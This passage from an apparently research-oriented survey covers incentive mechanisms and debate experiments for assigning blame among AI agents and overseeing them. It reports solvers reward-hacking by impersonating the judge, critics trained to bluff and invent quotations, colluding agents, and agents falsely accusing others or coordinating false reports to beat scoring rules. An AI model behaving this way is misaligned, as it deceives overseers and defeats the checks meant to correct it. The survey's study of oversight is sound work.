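Penalising only accusations that somebody proves false would spare honest accusers who lack proof. But q, the chance of exposing a false accusation, may be tiny when there are few records. If q is 1 percent, the penalty L has to be 99 times the gain G before lying stops being worthwhile. A penalty also doesn't deter an agent that sincerely blames B for deleting a file when a clean-up script deleted it, because that agent doesn't expect to be proved wrong.

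### When the judge waits for a second accuser

A judge who distrusts single accusations may wait for several. Pei and Strulovici's *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (2021) shows that waiting can make each accusation less informative, because it changes how offenders behave and what witnesses expect of one another.

Pei and Strulovici begin with the example of a judge who thinks each of two independent charges against a defendant has an 80 percent chance of being true, and who convicts only above 90 percent. Neither charge meets the standard, but the chance that the defendant committed at least one of the crimes is 96 percent. Some legal scholars have argued for convicting in such cases. Pei and Strulovici call this the aggregate rule and compare it with the usual rule, which requires sufficient proof of a specific crime.

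In their model, a manager has two opportunities to break the rules, and a different employee would witness each violation. An employee who accuses the manager suffers retaliation or stigma, and suffers more if the judge acquits. Employees want to see offenders punished, but some also like the manager or hold a grudge against them. The punishment is severe compared with what the manager gains from a violation.

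An earlier version by Pei and Strulovici (2020) sets out what happens under the aggregate rule.

1. Suppose one accusation were sometimes enough to convict. Two would be stronger evidence, so they would always be enough. The manager would then never risk a violation, and a judge who knew this would never convict. That contradicts the starting point, so conviction must require both employees to accuse.
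2. A manager who is safe with one accuser but not with two commits at most one violation.
3. An employee who sees a violation therefore infers that the other employee probably saw none and is less likely to accuse. Accusing alone leads to an acquittal and retaliation, so the employee has a reason to keep quiet.
4. An employee who saw nothing thinks it more likely that the other one saw a violation. Someone with a grudge now has a better chance that a false accusation will find support.

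True accusations become rarer and false ones more common, until the judge learns almost nothing from an accusation. If accusations carry no information, the share of innocent people among those convicted is the same as among everyone the judge might convict. Keeping wrongful convictions to 10 percent of the total would then require about 90 percent of managers to be guilty, and in this equilibrium about 90 percent of them are.

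In the 2020 version, as the number of potential witnesses grows, each becomes more likely to accuse, but the judge learns less from all the reports together. A milder punishment can help, because one accusation may then be enough to convict. Fewer managers break the rules under the milder punishment, but those who do may break them more than once.

Judging each charge separately avoids much of the problem. The chance of conviction then rises in equal steps with each accusation, so committing one violation doesn't change how much another would add to the risk of conviction. An employee who sees a violation learns nothing about what the other employee saw. In the 2020 version, as the punishment grows, accusations under this rule become almost perfectly informative and violations become rare.

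Pei and Strulovici find that separate charges are better only in some cases. In the 2021 version, the rule that minimises the expected number of violations depends on how many wrongful convictions the judge will tolerate and how common false accusers are. They measure the latter with an index, R, which is higher when fewer witnesses have a motive to lie. With a 10 percent limit on wrongful convictions, conviction in equal steps does better than requiring two accusers only if R is above 5.5. With a 30 percent limit, R need only be above about 2.2.

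The extra loss an accuser suffers when the judge acquits the accused works much like a penalty for rejected accusations. An operator that penalizes AI agents for rejected reports, and also waits for two reports before shutting an agent down, could therefore recreate the conditions for the bad equilibrium. This requires an offending agent that understands the rule and limits its misconduct accordingly. Pei and Strulovici say their results also hold in an extension where false accusers are sometimes caught and punished.

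### Prompt and delayed accusations

Requiring two accusers works better when offenders tend to reoffend. Lee and Suen (2020), in *Credibility of Crime Allegations*, studied accusations of sexual misconduct, which often come without physical evidence and sometimes years after the event. They gave true victims and false accusers ("libelers") the same costs and the same benefit from an arrest, so that any difference in credibility would have to come from what each expects other people to do.

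In their model, a guilty person may harm someone in each of two periods, and an innocent person may acquire a libeler, or false accuser, in each. The police make an arrest only after two accusations. Because many offenders repeat their crimes, a victim is more likely to have a fellow victim than a libeler is to have a fellow libeler.

Victims and libelers both have some reason to wait, since an accusation nobody supports hurts the accuser and achieves nothing. But speaking early can encourage another victim who has stayed silent to come forward. This matters more to victims, because the person they accuse is more likely to have other victims. They therefore report promptly more often than libelers, who more often wait for somebody else to accuse and then join in.

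Suppose a victim thinks there is a 60 percent chance that another victim exists, and a libeler thinks there is a 20 percent chance that another libeler exists. Suppose also that victims and libelers are equally common and that nobody minds waiting for an arrest. Lee and Suen's equations then imply that 45 percent of victims report at once, compared with 17 percent of libelers. Starting from even odds, one prompt accusation raises the probability of guilt to 67 percent. Adding a delayed accusation raises it to 84 percent, while adding a second prompt one raises it to 89 percent. A delayed accusation is therefore weaker evidence than a prompt one, but still substantial.

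Lee and Suen also consider reporting systems that hold accusations in confidence until two people have named the same person. Eight universities had adopted one such system, Callisto, by 2017. Such a system removes the reason to wait, but two accusations made through it are less credible than two made in public. If the authorities require strong evidence, forcing everyone to use it can even make victims less willing to report.

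The two economic models lead to opposite advice because they describe different kinds of offenders. Copies of an AI model that share a bad habit are like Lee and Suen's repeat offenders. If A catches one copy deleting a test, other agents have probably caught other copies doing the same. An agent that limits itself to one violation because it knows how the judge decides is closer to Pei and Strulovici's manager.

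The accusers in both models are not suspects themselves. If A is guilty, it might accuse B at once to tell its story first, and a prompt accusation would then be a poor sign of honesty.

### Why the most culpable party may get the best deal

Prosecutors sometimes offer a suspect a lighter sentence in return for evidence against an accomplice. Kobayashi (1992), in *Deterrence with Multiple Defendants*, explains why the most culpable defendant may get the lightest sentence. The best offer to each defendant depends on how likely a conviction is without a deal, and on how much that defendant can raise the chance of convicting the others. If the defendants who are easiest to convict also have the most evidence against the others, giving the most culpable defendant the lowest penalty can maximise deterrence.

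Suppose A planned the deletion of the test file and kept B's messages about it, while B only carried out part of the plan. Each faces a penalty of 10 if convicted. With no deal, A has a 60 percent chance of conviction and B a 20 percent chance, so their expected penalties are 6 and 2. A's cooperation would raise B's chance of conviction to 90 percent, while B's cooperation would raise A's only to 70 percent.

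| Deal | A's expected penalty | B's expected penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| A cooperates for a certain penalty of 6 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| B cooperates for a certain penalty of 2 | 7 | 2 | 9 |

The deal with A deters a future pair of agents most, even though A planned the deletion and gets a lighter penalty than B. *Plea bargaining with multiple defendants and its deterrence effect* (Berg and Kim, 2018) presents a later model in which plea bargaining also reduces crime, because the information gained outweighs the effect of the lighter sentences.

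These arguments are about deterrence, and the example assumes that A's evidence is real. Genuine messages are useful to the judge no matter who kept them. If A can offer only its word, leniency gives it more to gain from a false accusation, so deterring one requires a higher chance of exposure. The planner also probably knows enough about the incident to make a false story convincing.

### Scoring agents' reports against each other

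Exposure requires somebody to find out the truth. Another approach is to reward each agent when its report fits what the others say. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) shows that under strong assumptions this can make honesty optimal for AI agents even when the designer can't observe the truth.

In the example, two agents each receive a private signal, high or low. The true state is equally likely to be 1 or 0. If it is 1, both signals are high. If it is 0, one is high and the other is low. An agent with a low signal therefore knows that the other's is high, while an agent with a high signal believes there is a two-thirds probability that the other's is also high.

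The designer treats each report as a prediction of what the other agent will report. If a report implies a probability p for what the other agent actually says, its score is 2p minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities it implies. This gives the following scores.

| Agent reports | Other agent reports high | Other agent reports low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Low | 1 | −1 |

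If the other agent is honest, an agent with a low signal gets 1 for reporting it truthfully and 7/9 for lying. An agent with a high signal expects 5/9 for reporting truthfully and 1/3 for lying. Honesty scores 2/9 more in both cases, and the designer can multiply all the scores by a number Λ large enough that this advantage exceeds anything an agent could gain by lying.

The method works only if the designer knows what an agent with each signal believes about the others. These beliefs must also differ from signal to signal, because otherwise the score can't separate a true report from a false one. If a lie is worth 100 to an agent, Λ must be at least 450 in this example. If the beliefs differed by only one percentage point, Λ would have to be at least 500,000. Bergemann and colleagues allow rewards of any size, because a reward to an AI agent need not cost the designer money. They also assign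 a reward of minus infinity to actions the designer doesn't want. They present the result as a benchmark, and a real training process would have to use limited rewards.

False reports can also form an equilibrium. In the deleted-file example, suppose exactly one agent deleted the file and the operator asks each agent whether it did. Each agent scores 1 if one confesses and the other denies, and −1 if their answers match. If A is guilty and honest, an innocent B does best by denying the deletion. But if A is guilty and B expects A to deny it, B scores better by falsely confessing. With a large enough Λ, A's denial and B's false confession form an equilibrium. The score measures whether the reports fit the expected pattern, and coordinated lies can fit it as well as the truth does. Bergemann and colleagues leave ruling out unwanted equilibria to future work.

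They do cite some experimental support for the general idea. Qiu and colleagues (2026) used a separate expert model to estimate how likely one agent's answer was, given another's, so the designer didn't need to know the agents' beliefs. Training on answers ranked this way recovered most of the accuracy that language models had lost when the researchers trained them to deceive.

### Deposits that a rejected report forfeits

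An accuser's deposit secures its penalty before it speaks. In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed a scheme for robots and other AI agents that act in the physical world and might collude, for instance by dividing profitable tasks among themselves.

1. Every agent pays an honesty deposit when it joins the system.
2. An agent that knows of a planned collusion can report it anonymously, and pays a second deposit of the same size.
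3. The system manager watches the accused agents to see whether they behave as the report predicted.
4. If they do, the accused agents lose their honesty deposits. The reporter receives this money and gets its own deposits back.
5. If they don't, the manager rejects the report and the reporter forfeits its second deposit.

Only the first valid report earns a reward, so each member of a colluding group has a reason to report before the others. If the honesty deposit is large enough, each does better by reporting than by continuing to collude. The required deposit is roughly half of what all the system's tasks would pay in total, which is a large sum for an agent that does only a small share of them.

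The scheme depends heavily on how often the manager catches false accusations. An agent that falsely accuses one other gains a deposit if it is believed and loses one if it is caught, so by the break-even formula the manager must catch at least half of such lies to make them unprofitable. If the agent accuses four others, it could gain four deposits while still risking only one, so the manager must catch at least 80 percent. Liu, Chen and colleagues aim for a manager that almost never accepts a report against an honest agent, and they assume that the manager itself is honest.

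Liu, Chen and colleagues rely on later behaviour to tell true reports from false ones, but the accused may abandon a real plan, and the honest reporter would then lose its deposit. Their answer is that colluders may have pledged money to one another, and the reporter would receive the pledges of those who withdraw. This protects the reporter only if such pledges exist. Innocent behaviour can also look like collusion. They acknowledge elsewhere that when a robot's grip is slightly off, the object may simply have slipped. Such an accident could make a false report appear true.

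The scheme could help if A warned on Monday that B planned to delete the test file on Tuesday, because the manager could watch the repository. If A accused B after the file was gone, nothing B did later would confirm or refute the accusation, and the manager would have to weigh A's word against B's to decide whether A forfeits its deposit.

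## Experiments on whether AI debate helps a judge

Researchers have tested how often judges, either people or weaker AI models, reach the right verdict with the help of a debate. Debate has helped most clearly when the debaters could show the judge genuine evidence that the judge lacked. When the judge could already see the whole problem, the benefit depended largely on whether the judge checked the debaters' claims. Training a critic to defeat its opponent also taught the critic to bluff when the judge was too weak to check its claims.

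### Hidden stories and verified quotations

According to Quanta Magazine, language models were too weak to debate when Irving and colleagues were developing the idea, so the researchers relied on conceptual arguments and a toy experiment. Later researchers had capable debaters but needed a judge who knew less than the debaters, and many did this by hiding a text from the judge.

The experiment by Arnesen, Rein and Michael in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) is typical. The questions are about short stories that only the debaters can read. Each debater defends one of two answers, and the judge learns about the story only from the passages they quote. The researchers compare the judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it has no help or only a single adviser.

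Two earlier teams added a tool that marked a quotation as genuine if it matched the story word for word, so the judge didn't have to trust a debater about what the text said. A debater could still pick a misleading passage, but its opponent could respond with another genuine one. Like Milgrom and Roberts's interested parties, the debaters could hide evidence but couldn't forge it. The tool checked only the wording, and the judge still had to decide what the quotations meant.

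Two studies found that debate helped judges answer correctly. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues used human debaters, and judges were right 84 percent of the time with debate and 74 percent with a single adviser. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues used AI debaters. With debate, AI judges were right 76 percent of the time and human judges 88 percent, compared with 48 and 60 percent when they had no help.

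Some of this benefit came from the debaters finding evidence for the judge, since debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story too. Also in 2024, a team at Google DeepMind tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could see in full. Debate's lead over a single adviser was smaller on these problems, and debate didn't consistently beat a judge working alone.

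In the deleted test file example, a long log that neither agent can edit is the closest equivalent to the hidden story. Agents A and B could each quote lines from it, and software could confirm that the quotes match the log.

### Why consultancy can be too easy to beat

The single adviser in these comparisons is called a consultant. The consultant, which can be an AI system or a person, argues for one answer and takes the judge's questions without an opponent. Researchers often assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes this work and reports that judges are less accurate in that setup than with debate. With human consultants, many of the errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

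Assigning the consultant the wrong answer half the time can make debate look better than it is. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Julian Michael noted that the AI judge in an earlier study believed the consultant about 90 percent of the time. If a judge does this whether or not the consultant is right, and the consultant is wrong half the time, the judge will be right only 50 percent of the time. The same judge would be right 70 percent of the time if the consultant chose its own answer and was right 75 percent of the time. Debate that produced 65 percent accuracy would therefore look better than consultancy only if the consultant's answer was assigned.

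Arnesen, Rein and Michael addressed the judge's gullibility by training a judge whose confidence better matched its accuracy. They trained the debaters by having them debate copies of themselves. Debate was the only method they tested in which stronger advocates made the judge significantly more accurate.

Another remedy is open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it produced. This is a fairer comparison if developers want to know whether adding an opponent improves on an ordinary AI assistant. But forcing the consultant to defend a false answer may be closer to questioning a guilty suspect, which has to do the same.

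### When the judge can see the whole problem

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested whether debate gives a weak judge better grounds for rewarding a stronger model, with open consultancy as the baseline. One model proposed a solution, and a second copy of it, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed. The judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark.

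The researchers scored the judge on how well it recognised correct and incorrect solutions, weighting the two equally. They also read transcripts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem itself before reaching a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score with debate | Judge checked, in consultancy | Judge checked, in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
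| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 points, not significant | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 points, not significant | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the three pairs where the judge kept checking. In the other two, the judge checked less once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the critic's disagreement as testimony instead of testing it. The critics in those pairs were also no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, so the judge had little to gain from listening to them. The two problems occurred together, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. A simpler prompt for the judge cut the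 gain in the first pair to 7.3 points.

Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more incorrect solutions. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges accepted 7.3 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. In the programming pair where debate had helped, replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't help the judge as much as debate did. The judge's verdict after the critic's opening matched its verdict after the full debate in 94 to 99 percent of cases, so further rounds of argument made almost no difference.

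The critics in this experiment had little reason to invent flaws. They were free to agree with the proposer, both sides could win, and no training rewarded them for defeating the proposer. They mostly erred by endorsing incorrect solutions, and less often by making up objections. An agent that avoids blame by accusing another does have a reason to invent flaws.

### Judges who start with the wrong belief

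A judge may also have an opinion before the debate begins, as an operator might if one agent had caused trouble in the past. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with 507 people and several AI models as judges. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. A judge who wrongly believes that supersonic airliners never flew, for example, will probably also believe a false statement about how the United States regulated them.

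About half of the human judges began with a false general belief about their topic. Each judge chose between two specific statements, read a debate about them and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who had three turns of up to 100 words each. The instructions required each debater to keep arguing for its assigned side, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have started to agree.

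Accuracy in the debate group rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Among people who questioned a single consultant, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance. These results favour debate, but not decisively. Judging by the percentages, the groups had only about 90 and 80 people respectively, too few to rule out chance as the cause of the gap between the final scores. The debate group also started ten points lower, which left it more room to improve. Even after the debate, people were wrong more than 40 percent of the time on questions with two possible answers.

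The table gives the results for AI judges that were not told what to believe. The last column is the p-value, the probability of a change at least this large if debate made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant if the p-value is below .05.

| AI judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
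| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

GPT-5.2's improvement was statistically significant, but Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4 also became less accurate after questioning a consultant, and that drop, from 84.4 to 76.6 percent, was significant. The small open model Gemma-3-4B ended up slightly less accurate than random guessing.

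These figures don't show that people are better judges than AI models. Most of the models already knew at least 85 percent of the answers, so a persuasive falsehood could lower their accuracy more than the truth could raise it.

Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to hold true or false beliefs, which brought their starting accuracy close to that of the human judges. Debate then raised accuracy from 50.3 to 60.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 53.8 to 60.9 percent for GPT-4o, but Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at about 51 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 judges told to hold a false belief were right 13.1 percent of the time before the debate and 8.1 percent after it. A judge that keeps a false belief here may be following its instructions rather than failing to understand the debate.

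Combining several people's verdicts worked better than relying on one. When Carro and colleagues regrouped the participants and counted each group's majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it. Letting people discuss the debate brought no further improvement. Among panels of three identical AI judges, discussion could make verdicts worse. When only one judge on a panel had the right answer, that judge gave it up in 25.8 percent of cases, while a judge who was alone in having the wrong answer corrected it in 17.7 percent. The pattern reversed when the panel contained different models. An operator using several copies of one model as judges would probably do better to collect their votes separately.

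### Arguing against one's own beliefs

In most of these experiments, a debater "lies" by defending an answer the researchers know is wrong, whether or not the debater believes it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tried to separate false statements from insincere ones by using moral dilemmas and contested opinions, which have no answer key.

The researchers asked four models, o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 300 scenarios. Each model answered each scenario five times, then answered a reworded version of it. The researchers treated a stable answer as the model's belief and kept the 145 scenarios on which all four models were consistent. The models then debated one another with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. In one version, each model argued both sides of every question.

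The models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. This supports the idea that lying is harder than telling the truth, which would help an innocent suspect facing a guilty one. But the judge was also a language model and may have shared the debaters' leanings, in which case a position the models favored would win more often whether or not the debater arguing for it was sincere. However, when another model compared pairs of arguments outside the debate, it rated the insincere ones higher, particularly for clarity and relevance.

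Other results are less encouraging. Before some debates, the researchers described a judge whose view was the opposite of the model's own, then let the model choose which side to argue. Models tended to choose the judge's side. When debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured the second speaker, who could answer the first speaker's arguments and whose own last reply went unanswered. If two suspects accuse each other, letting one of them speak last could affect the verdict for reasons unrelated to guilt.

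### Letting an expert concede

Assigned sides prevent a debater from admitting that its opponent is right. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed a protocol that lets debaters concede.

1. Two expert models answer a question separately. The protocol applies when their answers differ and at least one is right.
2. Each reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, a specific premise or step that explains why they disagree.
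3. Each either keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and explains why.
4. They repeat this until they agree or run out of turns.
5. A weaker judge reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

On three sets of expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1 percent of the time with this protocol and 49.2 percent with standard debate, which is about what they would get by choosing between the two answers at random.

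The judge does better because it has fewer disagreements to settle. Suppose the experts agree on the right answer in 50 percent of cases, agree on the wrong one in 20 percent, and disagree in the remaining 30 percent, where the judge can only guess and is right half the time. If the judge accepts whatever they agree on, it will be right in 50 + 15 = 65 percent of cases. In a debate where neither expert may concede, it would have to guess every time and would be right in 50 percent.

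Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts generally reason reliably and follow instructions. They say both protocols are similarly vulnerable to a fundamentally dishonest model, but the freedom to concede could make matters worse because it favors the expert that concedes less. Suppose a dishonest expert never concedes and an honest one concedes in a fifth of cases. The judge then accepts a false answer in those cases and guesses in the rest, so it is right 40 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent in the debate.

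In a dispute about blame, an agent that concedes is confessing, and the agent that gives way, as some of the models tested by Mao and colleagues did, may be the innocent one. But searching for a crux may still be useful when agents A and B are both trying to find out why a file disappeared and neither stands to lose from the answer. They might find that they disagree only about when a clean-up script ran, which the judge could look up.

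### What critics learn when their opponent's loss is their reward

The debaters' incentives have their full effect only in training, when a model can gradually learn what wins. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on difficult mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses an AI judge's verdicts as the reward. Reward hacking means learning to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

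In the debate version, one copy of the model solved a problem and another criticised the solution. The judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes favoured the solver, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the solver quickly learned to fool the judge. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or another participant. With a critic, the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with a critic, 72.6 percent without one, and 77.3 percent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, but without it accuracy also fell as training continued, and a developer who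 lacked the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

The critic became less candid during training. Its default instructions told it to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early on, but by the end it rarely did. Critics given openly adversarial instructions learned the same behaviour, which included pointing out steps the solver had actually skipped and quibbling about the problem's wording. In preliminary runs with no word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers capped critiques at 50 to 150 words.

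Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic now relied mainly on bluffing, which easily swayed the judge. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and used bold type and capital letters for emphasis.

The judge could check both kinds of claim because it had the problem and the solution. The word-for-word quotation tool from the earlier experiments would have exposed the invented quotations with almost no effort. Refuting a false claim about a misreading takes more work, because somebody has to compare the solution with the problem.

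Letting the solver rebut the critic also helped. The weakened judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for longer, and the solver became nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no rebuttal. The solver's rebuttals had their own faults, including accusatory language about the critic. Rebuttals had made almost no difference in the May 2026 experiment by Elasky and colleagues, perhaps because the critics had little reason to bluff and so gave the proposer less to expose. They also made no difference in preliminary runs with Kenton and colleagues' normal judge, which was less easily fooled.

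Researchers have not settled whether developers need to reward a critic for winning. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), researchers at Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques, then favouring those that did best with the judge. On 28 questions in programming, formal proof and logic, the selected solutions were generally more accurate with a critic than when they were optimised against the judge alone. Favouring the most effective critiques brought no clear further gain. If this held in real training, developers could use a critic without rewarding it for winning, and so avoid teaching it to bluff.

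In preliminary runs, however, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver was no better than no critic. The results may differ because their solver had much longer to find a fixed critic's weaknesses. The Arcadia researchers say their own method may have applied too little pressure to show the value of a trained critic.

### Suspects are missing from the experiments

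In these experiments, the debaters choose or are assigned sides on questions about stories, mathematics, code, science or ethics. None of the questions is about a debater's own actions, so a debater has no past misconduct to hide and doesn't become the culprit when the judge clears its opponent. A debater that loses receives a lower score at most. The experiments therefore show how judges handle false answers, but not how they handle an agent that knows it is guilty and expects to lose its permissions if the judge finds out.

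The debates about hidden stories also can't represent cases where both debaters are guilty or neither is, because the judge knows that one of two answers is right. The experiments with a proposer and a critic come closer to such cases, because the judge can accept or reject a single claim without declaring anyone else wrong. But the critic can't be responsible for the mistake it reports.

There is little evidence about false objections, and it comes from experiments designed to measure something else. Elasky and colleagues classified their critics' errors but didn't reward those critics for attacking. Kenton and colleagues described the bluffing critic from its transcripts, and cited concurrent work in which critics also won with spurious objections. The Arcadia researchers noticed that their critics, which had no private space to think, sometimes listed several supposed flaws and withdrew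 them before finding a real one. They expected this to make the judge suspicious but didn't measure the effect.

None of these experiments was designed to measure how often a debater falsely attacks its opponent's honesty, or how much such an attack sways the judge. An experiment could have some agents delete a file, reward every agent for avoiding blame, and give the judge a reliable log in only half of the cases. Comparing how often guilty and innocent agents make accusations would then give the likelihood ratio of an accusation, both with and without a log that could expose a false one.

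## Laboratory comparisons of adversarial and neutral fact-finding

To find out who deleted the test file, an operator could let agents A and B argue against each other, or send a neutral investigator to question both and read whatever records exist. Legal systems face the same choice. In *Evidence*, Kaplan describes an inquisitorial system as one in which a public official investigates and decides the facts. In an adversarial system, each party finds and presents the evidence for its own version, and an impartial arbiter decides. AI debate is adversarial in this sense.

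Researchers have compared adversarial and neutral fact-finding in laboratories, where the experimenter controls the facts and so knows what the judge ought to learn. Adversarial fact-finding works best in these experiments when each party can discover what the other is hiding and the judge can check what they say.

### What partisan investigators look for and leave out

Defenders of the adversarial system often claim that opposing lawyers find more of the relevant facts. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, tested this with 104 first-year law students, who acted as attorneys in a case about a tavern fight. Zemp had knocked down his friend Adams, who then stabbed him with a piece of glass. The only issue was whether Adams had acted in self-defence.

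The students had five chances to buy facts about the fight. Each fact cost more points than the last, and the students believed that the points they kept would increase their pay. They then chose which facts to pass on to the judge. Half of them worked for a client and expected to earn more if the client won. The other half were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and their pay didn't depend on the verdict. The experimenters also set the share of facts favouring each attorney's side at 25, 50 or 75 percent.

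Partisan attorneys searched harder than neutral ones only when the facts were against them. With 25 percent of the facts in their favour, partisans bought about 26 facts on average, while neutral attorneys in the same position bought about 20. When the facts were balanced or favourable, the two groups didn't differ significantly. Partisans passed on almost nothing that hurt their clients, whereas neutral attorneys passed on roughly the mixture of facts they had found.

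Lind and colleagues then paired the students to see what a judge would have received from both attorneys. The first number in each cell of the table is the percentage of facts favouring one side. In pairs with one partisan, that side is the partisan's.

| Attorneys | Facts found 50–50 | Facts found 25–75 | Facts found 75–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neutral attorneys | about 50–50 | about 25–75 | about 75–25 |
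| One partisan, one neutral | 60–40 | 33–67 | 88–12 |
| Two partisans | about 50–50 | 36–64 | 64–36 |

When both attorneys were partisans, a lopsided case looked closer than it was, mostly because the attorney with the weak case bought more facts. That attorney bought 27.5 facts on average, about 7 of them favourable, while the attorney with the strong case bought 17, about 13 of them favourable. If each passes on only the favourable facts, the weaker side supplies 7 of the 20 facts the judge sees, or 35 percent. If both had bought 20 facts, the weaker side would have supplied 5 of 20, or 25 percent, which matches the original proportion.

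Lind and colleagues see this as protection against an unlucky search, because a party hurt by misleading early evidence will keep looking. But it also keeps a party with a strong case from showing how strong that case is. The extra search would help an agent that looks guilty, whether it is innocent or not.

Every kind of pair presented an average of 18 to 20 different facts to the judge, with no reliable differences, so opposition did not bring out more facts overall. No judge gave a verdict, so the experiment can't show which procedure leads to more correct decisions. It also had only five to ten pairs of each kind.

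The worst distortion came from pairing a partisan attorney with a neutral one. An operator would create the same pairing by letting a suspect agent argue its own defence while a neutral monitor reported everything it saw. The suspect would leave out the facts that hurt its case, but the monitor would still report the ones that helped it.

The students could withhold facts but couldn't invent them, and both attorneys bought facts from the same pool. In the deleted-file example, this would be like A and B both searching a log that neither could alter. Without such a log, each suspect knows things that the other may be unable to discover.

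### When the opponent doesn't know what to ask

*An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek, 2000) compared how often adversarial and neutral questioning revealed a fact that one party wanted to hide. Neutral questioning did better when only that party knew about the fact, while adversarial questioning did better when the opponent had some information about it.

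An opponent has a strong motive to challenge the other side, but it needs a hint to know what to ask about and can otherwise only guess. A neutral questioner may have no hint either, but it has no case of its own to argue and can ask both parties about everything.

The two procedures may also differ when the hidden fact never comes out. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, used their data to test the economist Hyun Song Shin's prediction that judges in the two systems react differently when this happens. A judge in an adversarial case can hold a party's silence against that party, as with B's missing recording, but not if nobody could have had the evidence.

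Suppose A deleted the file and tells the judge that B did it. B can correct this only if B knows what happened and can show it. If B was working on another task at the time, B can deny the charge but can't say what A did. If B watched A run the command but has no record of it, B can tell the judge what happened, but the judge has to weigh that against A's denial. If a complete log exists, B can search it and point to the line that records the deletion, even if B didn't see it happen.

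A neutral investigator could search the same log, so B is useful only if it has a better idea of where to look. Otherwise, letting B argue against A adds a motive to accuse without adding information.

### Experts whom the experimenters paid to mislead

Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, tested whether people can learn from two rivals, one of whom gains by deceiving them. *Competition in the Courtroom* (2009) analyses the same experiments further. The 324 participants were adults taking undergraduate classes. They answered mathematics questions from the SAT, an American university admissions test, and had 60 seconds to choose between two answers to each question. They gained 50 cents for each right answer and lost 50 cents for each wrong one.

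Before each question, the experimenters chose two participants as experts and showed them the correct answer. The other participants acted as judges and had to answer the question. One expert gained 50 cents for each judge who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for each who answered wrongly. The other expert's pay was the reverse, so the game between them was zero-sum. The judges knew that one expert wanted to help them and the other wanted to mislead them, but not which was which. Either expert could lie.

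Boudreau and McCubbins then changed the rules. In some rounds, an expert who lied paid a penalty of $1, $5 or $15. In others, the experimenters checked the experts' statements, either always or half the time, and replaced any lie with the truth before the judges heard it. Some of these checks also came with a small penalty for lying. In other rounds, without checks or penalties, the experts could exchange reasons, taking up to three turns each.

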